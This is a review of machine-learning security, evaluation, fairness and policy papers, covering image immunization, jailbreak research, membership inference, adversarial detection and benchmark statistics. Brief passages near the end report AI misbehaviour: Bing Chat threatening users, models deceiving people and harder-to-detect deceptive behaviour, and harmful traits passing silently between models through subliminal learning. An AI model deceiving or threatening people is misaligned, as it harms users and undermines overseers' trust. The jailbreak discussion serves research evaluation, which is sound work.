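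Papers that propose protections disagree about how fragile such protections are. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that others can often reverse protective noise, even with ordinary compression, and proposes a sturdier kind. *DIA* (2025) reports only a minor loss of protection after common processing such as compression and cropping. *DiffVax* (Ozden et al., 2026) describes its method as robust to counter-attacks and extends it to video. In *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the protection also worked on two editors against editing instructions that its designers had not used to create it.

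The closest successor to the shared pattern is *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026). Its pattern held up well against attempts to remove it with diffusion models. A shared pattern is more likely to leave visible marks than one fitted to each photo, but at limits of 8/255 and 10/255 this one was about as hard to see as those from competing methods.

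These tests cover only the cleaning methods and editors available at the time, so they can't show whether a photo posted today will resist an editor released next year, a difficulty Radiya-Dixit and colleagues identified. Commercial editors are also a problem because, as *MIRAGE* points out, most protection methods need access to the editor's internal weights. A shared pattern also lacks secret randomness for each user, so someone who learns to remove it from one photo can remove it from all of them.

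Still, the asymmetry matters less here than in face recognition. A company that identifies people needs only a rough match and can keep photos for years, whereas someone making a convincing fake needs a clean image, often soon. Protection that makes casual misuse harder for a year may be worth having, as long as people don't assume it is permanent.

### The case against more jailbreak papers

Researchers who attack language models also have considerable freedom to choose what to attack and when. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando argues that they are wasting this freedom. He compares jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which teams pursued small gains in image recognition accuracy.

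Rando regards jailbreaks as a tool for evaluating security features, because they test whether a model's refusals hold. The first jailbreak papers showed that refusals often didn't hold, and some later ones found new ways to attack models automatically and at scale. Since then, in his view, most papers have reported that a variant of a known method succeeds, say, 5% more often on a model already known to be vulnerable to that method, which reveals nothing new about why the defences fail. Showing that a small change gets past a patch doesn't help much either, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

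His model for a healthier field is research on buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it. After the first well-known paper on exploiting them, the papers that mattered introduced new classes of attack or defences against them, and researchers did not publish hundreds of variations.

He would still like to see jailbreak papers that do one of the following:

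- break a defence whose designers claim it is robust, using requests that the developer's policy actually forbids
- reveal a kind of vulnerability that nobody knew about
- study new products and settings, such as agents or models that take in images as well as text

He also asks people who build defences to meet high standards. He advises everyone else, by default, to work on harder problems in getting models to behave as intended.

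#### Objections

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* ends with three objections from colleagues. One is that researchers are bad at judging the value of their own work, so reviewers should do it. Rando agrees, but thinks that outside advice and self-reflection still help. Another is that incremental papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, and his only reply is that the same people might achieve more on other problems.

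The third is that models are becoming harder to break. Rando attributes most of this to the extra components around closed commercial systems, and says that every available system had still been broken in some way. Closed systems are also harder to study, so a lower attack success rate may be weak evidence that researchers understand the problem better.

A better objection, which Rando only touches on, is that a defence that stops a well-known attack may fail against a stronger version, and somebody has to build that version to find out. He points out that researchers still test defences with one of the early automated attacks and ignore its slightly improved successors, and he takes this as a sign that the successors added little. It could equally mean that the tests are too easy. Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found through several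 case studies that evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. This supports Rando's demand for high standards on defences, but it also gives a purpose to incremental attacks that would change the verdict on a defence.

#### Later practice

No post in ICLR's 2026 programme for the track presents a new jailbreak. Rando co-wrote a different kind of security post, *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. When a commercial service reveals the log-probabilities of possible next tokens, outsiders can also infer the precision in which the model calculates. Using 20 log-probabilities from a single request, he and his co-authors could distinguish four number formats, and they concluded that OpenAI had moved from 32-bit numbers in GPT-4 to a 16-bit format in GPT-4o. *Generative AI Archaeology*, from the same edition, surveys five types of discovery that outsiders have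 made about models, some by luck and some by using mathematical properties like this one.

This is the sort of work the 2025 post called for, but it is weak evidence that the post changed anything. Most jailbreak papers have always appeared outside the blog post track, and two of Rando's co-authors, Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini, had commented on drafts of his argument. Both also co-wrote the face recognition paper. The two posts therefore draw on overlapping groups of researchers, so their agreement on how to judge attacks and defences is less independent than it looks.

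### Was this text in the training data?

An unsuitable test can make an attack, as well as a defence, look good. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Such attacks matter for privacy and for finding out what data a developer used. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* won a best paper award at EMNLP 2024, a leading conference on language processing, for a new method of this kind. Maini and Suri (2025), in *Reassessing EMNLP 2024’s Best Paper*, conclude that the method does not hold up.

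Models tend to give higher probabilities to texts they were trained on, but also to texts made of common words. The award-winning method corrects for the effect of common words by comparing the model's probabilities with how often each token appears in a separate collection of texts. Its designers tested it on a set of patents they assembled, in which the texts from the training data ("members") and the other texts ("non-members") came from different periods.

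The time gap is a problem because an attack could exploit it without detecting anything about training. If the members are all from before 2020 and the non-members from after it, an attack could do well by noticing words like "COVID-19". It would then also misclassify an old text that the model had never seen as a member. The UVA Security Research Group, in its notice of *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, calls this "distribution inference", meaning that the attack detects which collection a text came from.

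Maini and Suri ran two experiments and report the results mainly as AUC (area under the curve). For this task, AUC is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. A perfect attack has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In the first experiment, both sets came from the Wikipedia part of the Pile, a public training dataset already split into training and validation texts, and there was no time gap between them. In the second, the two sets came from different sources, but neither had been in the training data, so a sound attack should have scored about 0.5.

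| Model | AUC, same source | True positives at 5% false positives, same source | AUC, neither set trained on | AUC of a simple baseline, neither set trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.542 | 7.1% | 0.667 | 0.636 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.492 | 5.4% | 0.689 | 0.671 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.600 | 10.3% | 0.637 | 0.656 |

The original paper reported AUCs of 0.7 and higher. On texts from the same source, the method did little better than chance on two of the three models. For Pythia-6.9B, it barely beat a baseline that uses only the model's loss (0.526) and did worse than one that compares the model with a second model (0.618). It scored higher on all three models when there was no membership to detect.

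*Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper* describes the second result as a high number of false positives, but an AUC does not quite measure that. The AUC shows that the scores separate two groups of unseen texts, while the number of false positives depends on the threshold the user sets. The simple baseline separated the groups about as well, so the fault lies in this kind of test, which would make almost any method look good. Maini and Suri did not rerun the patent benchmark with the time gap removed, so their explanation of the original numbers is an inference, though a convincing one. They give no data for their further claim that awards encourage rushed work.

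Membership inference can do better than this on other data. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes a later attack on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 32.00% of the members in a set of scientific papers, compared with 20.11% for the previous best attack. Even 20.11% is far above the 5–10% in the Wikipedia test, which allowed a false positive rate five times as high, so results on one set of texts are evidently a poor guide to results on another.

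One defence, differentially private training, limits what a model can reveal about any single record in its training data. *Building Blocks of Differentially Private Training*, in ICLR's 2025 list, introduces the components of this method.

### Detecting attacked inputs

A low AUC is also easy to misread. In *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, Sapenov and Sapenov (2026) tried to detect adversarial perturbations in texts given to a classifier. A perturbed text looks much like the original, so they examined how the model processes it.

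A layer's Jacobian describes how its output changes when its input changes slightly. Some changes to the input have a large effect and others hardly any. The condition number is the ratio of the largest effect to one of the smallest:

$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\text{low}}}$$

A layer whose condition number $\kappa$ is close to 1 responds about equally to changes in every direction, whereas a high $\kappa$ means that it amplifies changes in some directions far more than in others. The accepted abstract of *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox* reports lower condition numbers for attacked texts in the model's early layers, although the researchers had expected attacks to exploit uneven regions. The measure's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random clean one. It was 0.72 for the attack program TextFooler and 0.75 for DeepWordBug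 (both with $p = 0.001$), and 0.59 for a third program, PWWS ($p = 0.29$). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one for PWWS 29% of the time, so that result is no evidence of an effect.

According to the abstract, a rival measure, the cosine distance between the model's internal representations, "fails completely" with an AUC of about 0.25. This is a mistake, because a measure that fails completely has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 0.25 means that the measure ranks the attacked text as more suspicious only a quarter of the time, so reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.75, which equals the best result for the condition number.

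The researchers had, in effect, already reversed their own measure. They had expected attacked texts to have higher condition numbers, and if scored in that direction, their three AUCs would have been 0.28, 0.25 and 0.41. Choosing the direction after seeing the data is legitimate if fresh data then confirm it, but the same has to apply to the rival measure.

#### The result reverses

The conference slides report new data, with 1,000 examples for each attack, in which the early-layer effect no longer appears. The researchers used BERT, an older language model, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In layers 1 to 9, AUCs were close to 0.5. In layer 12, the last, attacked texts had *higher* condition numbers than clean texts, as the researchers had first expected. The average was 38.5 for texts attacked with TextFooler, compared with 20.2 for clean texts.

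| Attack | AUC in the abstract (lower $\kappa$, early layers) | AUC in the slides (higher $\kappa$, layer 12) | AUC in the slides without fine-tuning (layer 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.72 | 0.907 | 0.517 |
| PWWS | 0.59 | 0.859 | 0.502 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.75 | 0.847 | 0.545 |

In this larger test, cosine distance scored between 0.46 and 0.58, so it was indeed close to useless. The new result is much stronger than the old one, and it disappears without fine-tuning, which suggests that the signal comes from what the model learned about the classification task. But it replaces the original finding, and the "paradox" in the title no longer describes it.

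*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter et al., 2026) found that attacked inputs often lie in large, flat regions where a model is confidently wrong. This seems closer to the abstract than to the slides, but both findings could be true because flatness and conditioning are different properties. For example, a layer whose largest effect is 0.02 and whose smallest is 0.001 hardly responds to anything, yet its condition number is 20.

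Sapenov and Sapenov recommend monitoring layer 12 while a model is in use. They leave open whether an attacker could change the classifier's answer while keeping the condition number low. TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug don't take the condition number into account. Until someone tests an attack that does, the AUCs of 0.85–0.91 apply only to attackers who don't know about the detector.

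## Language model behaviour, evaluation, fairness and policy

In two posts from 2025, researchers dispute claims about language models but largely accept the measurements behind them. One claim is that truthfulness sits in a few small parts of a model, and the other is that models cannot reason. Two other posts are about competing definitions of fairness and how much evidence regulators need before they act.

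### Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is?

Interpretability researchers often try to find the part of a model that encodes a behaviour, which is called localization. A common test is to edit the model's internal activity at the suspected place and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) argue that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the behaviour is encoded there.

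They start from an earlier method, inference-time intervention (ITI), and apply it to Alpaca-7B. This model has 1,024 attention heads, small units that pass information between the words of a text. The data come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. ITI has three steps:

1. For each head, fit a simple classifier, called a probe, that predicts from the head's activity whether an answer is true.
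2. Pick the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, calculate the average difference in activity between true and false answers, and add a multiple of it while the model writes.

Wang and Veitch scored the results by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, since a model could be truthful by saying nothing useful. Editing the 16 chosen heads worked far better than editing 16 random ones ($p = 1.6\times10^{-8}$), which looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

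However, ITI uses the same activity to choose the heads and to design the edits. If a head's probe is poor, the calculated difference is mostly noise, so the edit will be poor. The random heads may have failed only because their edits were bad. A fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each location.

#### Finding the best edit

Wang and Veitch found such edits with IPO, a training method related to DPO. They paired a truthful answer $y^+$ to each question $x$ with a false answer $y^-$ and trained the model $\pi$ to minimise

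$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Training favours the truthful answer until the gap between the two log-ratios reaches $1/(2\tau)$. At $\tau=0.1$, the target gap is 5, so the truthful answer becomes about 148 times as likely relative to the false one as it was before. (The formula in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* mistakenly has "argmax", which would maximise the error.)

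To confine the edit to certain heads, they adapted LoRA, a technique that trains a small addition to a model's weights. A layer combines its heads' outputs $o$ using weights $W_h$ for each head $h$. The edit adds

$$\langle a,o\rangle\sum_h W_h b_h$$

to the layer's result. The vector $b_h$ is the direction in which the edit pushes head $h$, and the number $\langle a,o\rangle$ sets how hard it pushes for the current text. Setting $b_h$ to zero everywhere except at the chosen heads restricts the edit to them.

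Training without this restriction gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness. The best edit at ITI's 16 heads did about as well. In many cases, so did the best edits at the same 16 random heads that had done badly under ITI. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the fully trained model, though none of the five had an accurate probe. At that rate, roughly 200 of the model's heads would each do the same.

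#### What this rules out

The result undermines the inference that a behaviour is encoded in a particular place because an edit there changes it. It also means that watching 16 heads is not enough to monitor a model's truthfulness, since changes elsewhere can alter it just as much.

But location matters to some extent, because 19 of the 24 single heads did not match full training. ITI's heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers rather than the text it generates. These heads may therefore be somewhat connected to what the model "knows", though Wang and Veitch caution that this is not rigorous evidence either.

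The single-head edits are also not fully local. The method restricts $b$ but not $a$, so the other 31 heads in the layer still affect the strength of each edit. A stricter test would restrict both. This limitation doesn't support the original claim, because it also applies to the edits at ITI's heads.

The experiment covers one model and one behaviour, so it shows that the inference can fail but not how often. Research on stored facts also suggests that it can fail. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in 2023 that a standard method for locating a fact did not help identify the best layer to edit to change that fact. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that finding the right parameters makes it easier to remove knowledge from a model.

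### How uncertain is a benchmark score?

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 72% to 88%. A rival that scores 85% on a test of this size may be no better.

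This formula fails for extreme scores. A model with 100 correct answers out of 100 would have a standard error of zero, implying that it could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval avoids this problem, giving about 96% to 100% for the perfect score and 71% to 87% for the score of 80. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual method produces error bars that are too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

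#### A case study in mathematical reasoning

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, applies such statistics to *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a widely shared Apple paper by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues. The Apple researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that has probably leaked into many models' training data. They turned each question into a template and changed the names and numbers to make 50 new versions. The 25 models they tested had scores that varied between versions and were usually lower than on the original questions. The researchers concluded that language models do not perform formal reasoning.

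Ivanova and colleagues found the variation unsurprising. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B got 74% on the original questions, which gives a Wilson interval of about 65% to 82%. Its scores on the new versions ranged from about 69% to 81%. The models varied less than this simple calculation predicts, probably because all 50 versions share the same templates. If a model always solves some templates and always fails others, its total score changes little.

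They then used Fisher's exact test to check, for each model, whether chance could explain the difference in performance between the original and new questions. At the usual 5% threshold, three models did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference.

The 21 models may still have declined. With only 100 original questions, a model that scores 80% has to drop about eight points before such a test detects the decline. The test also doesn't account for the link between each original question and its variants, because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not published results for individual questions.

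Testing several models together can detect a smaller but consistent decline. Ivanova and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the drops outweigh the rises. Related models tend to behave alike, so the team tested one model from each of seven families, first the largest and then the smallest. The two-sided p-values were 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general decline.

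Even a real decline might come from harder arithmetic. In the paper's example template, about a child's toys, the original total was 62, but the new totals ranged from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models correctly added numbers of different lengths, and used the results to estimate the effect on this question. For Phi-3.5-mini, they estimated that the larger numbers would cut the chance of getting every calculation right from 86.6% to 82.1%. The model's actual decline across all the questions was 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated effect was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover only one template, so they don't show how common the problem was.

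In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) later confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers overall. They retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for each template's difficulty, and 8 showed a significant change. Number size explained half of the remaining cases. Some models therefore do worse on altered questions, as the original paper claimed, but it was wrong to draw one conclusion about all of them.

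#### Irrelevant information

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause to each question that was meant to make no difference to the answer. Ivanova and colleagues agreed that every model did significantly worse on these questions, and considered this the most interesting result in Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

Ambiguous wording may explain much of the drop in accuracy when irrelevant clauses are added to maths problems. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used one model to write 945 such clauses and another to judge them. The second model classified only 117 as truly irrelevant. The rest might reasonably affect the answer, such as a remark that some of a player's three-point baskets later counted as two-pointers. GPT-4o and two newer models declined on the full set much as in the original paper, but lost only 0 to 2 points when tested with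 the 117 irrelevant clauses, a loss statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A sample of 117 can't rule out a drop of a few points, but it does rule out one of 30. The comparison is indirect because Apple never released its own clauses. The filter may also have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore. When a second judge kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, the drop was again close to zero.

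*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post by Zairah Mustahsan, reviews statistical methods for evaluating models that give different answers to the same question. It argues that these methods exist but researchers use them unevenly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a report on the subject in February 2026. According to Future Ethics, the report distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general, and recommends that evaluators disclose the assumptions behind their statistics.

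### Two definitions of fairness

*Fairness in AI* (Defrance, 2024), a poster in that year's track, explains work by Anthis and Veitch on how two definitions of fairness are related.

Group fairness compares a model's results across groups, such as men and women. Let $A$ be the group, $D$ the model's prediction and $Y$ the recorded outcome. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among cases with the same".

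| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people who get a positive prediction | $D\perp A$ |
| Equalized odds | The rates of true positives and true negatives | $D\perp A\mid Y$ |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | How often positive and negative predictions turn out right | $Y\perp A\mid D$ |

Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group and had everything affected by group membership changed too. For example, a person of a different race might have had a different postcode or school, so hiding race from the model is not enough. *Fairness in AI* cites Amazon's hiring tool, which did not receive applicants' gender but still favoured men, because gender affects how people write.

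#### How a causal graph connects them

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. It shows which of a person's features depend on their group. A model that uses only features that do not depend on the group is counterfactually fair. How the data became biased determines which group fairness measure the model also satisfies.

In one case, the bias is in the recorded outcome. If the police search one group's cars more often, they record more crimes for that group even if everyone commits crimes at the same rate. The features that don't depend on the group are then statistically independent of it, so the predictions satisfy demographic parity.

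In another case, both the group and the outcome affect who gets into the dataset. Suppose a nutrition study draws on two groups of 100 people, and half of each group eat healthily. A model that ignores everything related to the group labels 80% of healthy eaters and 20% of the others healthy. Everyone in the first group joins the study, so the model labels 40 + 10 = 50 of 100 people healthy, or 50%. In the second group, all 50 healthy eaters join but only 10 of the others do, so the model labels 40 + 2 = 42 of 60 people healthy, or 70%. Demographic parity fails because these rates differ, but equalized odds holds because the model is equally accurate for healthy eaters in both groups, and for unhealthy ones.

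In the third case, both a person's group and their other features affect whether they end up in the data. For example, gender and school subjects both influence who studies engineering. The matching measure is conditional use accuracy equality.

Defrance reports a test on a synthetic version of the standard Adult dataset, with an invented protected group and each type of bias added in turn. The model was counterfactually fair by design because it averaged the predictions a person would receive inside and outside the group. The table shows the difference between groups on each measure, where zero means equal treatment.

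| Bias in the data | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Conditional use accuracy equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection by outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection by features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

Each time, the expected measure is close to zero and the other two are not.

#### The assumptions

The connection requires a correct causal graph, a way to isolate the features that don't depend on the group, and a single type of bias. The simulation met these conditions because its designers built the bias in. With real data, people have to justify their choice of graph, and two types of bias may occur together. If they do, none of the three measures is guaranteed to hold.

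The third case needs one more assumption. The graph makes the outcome independent of the group among people with the same relevant features, but conditional use accuracy equality compares people with the same *prediction*. A yes-or-no prediction groups together people with quite different features. The step is valid if the prediction contains all the information those features give about the outcome, as an accurate probability would.

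Defrance's abstract also reverses the result. It states that a model that satisfies a group measure is counterfactually fair, whereas the experiment starts with a counterfactually fair model and checks the group measures. The abstract's claim does not hold in general. If a model wrongly rejected ten women because of their gender and wrongly accepted ten others for the same reason, the acceptance rates would still be equal, so the model could satisfy demographic parity while treating 20 individuals unfairly.

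### How much evidence should regulators wait for?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, respond to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before governments regulate AI. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that the existing evidence is biased:

- Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users in 2023, but the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.
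- Some harms are hard to measure. Researchers can easily find openly hostile statements about a social group, but subtle associations are harder to detect.
- A good safety record can hide a serious danger. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.
- Researchers are unrepresentative of humanity and may overlook problems elsewhere, such as those related to caste in India. A study of 100 influential machine learning papers also found that they emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethics.
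- Much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, and most computer science academics have at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies.

They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

#### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify delaying substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing knowledge.

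*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* lists 15 such measures. Developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, have outsiders assess them too, and report serious incidents. Governments would set up research institutes and protect whistleblowers. Courts could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. This last measure addresses a perverse incentive: lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. If every developer had to document risks, a company would get less legal protection from not writing them down.

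#### The reply

*Pitfalls* singles out *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and 16 co-authors. Casper and his co-authors criticise its recommendations as vague and point out that five of the 17 had business affiliations that the article didn't disclose. The missing disclosures matter for readers' trust, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

According to that argument, significant legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risks. Bommasani and his co-authors demand a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, so they could accept many of the 15 measures. Those who want firmer evidence can reply that a process rule is a commitment too. Lawmakers have to set a threshold for which systems a register includes, and they need some idea of which risks a report should look for. If they choose badly,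 companies and regulators may spend years on the wrong problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also warns that early choices can have lasting effects, but it treats this as a reason to assess risks early.

Casper and his co-authors call the downside of registration "practically negligible" but don't estimate it. They note that leading developers have already promised to take some of the more demanding measures. Their historical examples are also one-sided, since tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change all turned out to be real dangers. A fair comparison would include technologies whose feared dangers never appeared, and the burden that early rules imposed in those cases.

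The reply is a good argument for making such rules easy to change, but a weaker one for doing without incident reports, because regulators need those reports to find out whether they chose the wrong problems. The two sides may also disagree less about evidence than their slogans suggest, because *The California Report* counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened.

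### Steering, debate, private tests and humanlike AI

A concept activation vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept. Researchers can steer the model by shifting its activity along that direction, much as ITI does. According to ICLR's abstract of *Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), these vectors can change a text's style efficiently but cannot handle short pieces of factual knowledge.

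In multi-agent debate, several language models discuss a question before settling on an answer. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (2025) compares five debate frameworks on nine benchmarks and finds no consistent gain over simpler single-agent methods, even when the debates use more computation.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses companies such as Scale AI that test models on private data. Private questions are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't easily check them. The post warns of conflicts of interest, and of bias even when evaluators act in good faith.

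*"I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF"* (2025) calls for research on AI systems whose output people perceive as humanlike. It argues that researchers have neglected this humanlike behaviour, and that nobody can fully understand the effects of generative AI without studying it.

### Subliminal learning and misaligned behaviour

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025. In one experiment, they gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a "student" model on them, and the student also came to prefer owls. The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point, which suggests that the numbers carry statistical traces of the teacher rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode.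 Developers often train one model on another's output, so a harmful trait could spread even if they remove all visibly harmful text.

In *An Overview of Subliminal Learning* (2026), Spillard and Martin review research on how a trait can pass between models. Individual experiments show that this can happen under chosen conditions, but not how likely it is in ordinary training. The review's main addition is a discussion of what is still missing before the effect could become a real-world concern.

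*Misalignments and RL Failure Modes in the Early Stage of Superintelligence* (2026), by Yang, Yan and Wang, surveys work on deceptive behaviour, failures of reinforcement learning and traits that emerge in large models. (The track's website lists it under its later title, *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*.) In ICLR's abstract, the researchers argue that such behaviour is becoming harder for people to detect as models grow more capable. A survey like this helps readers compare failures that separate papers describe in different terms, but it does not retest them. Retesting matters because findings in this field can weaken on re-examination, as did the claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead people.
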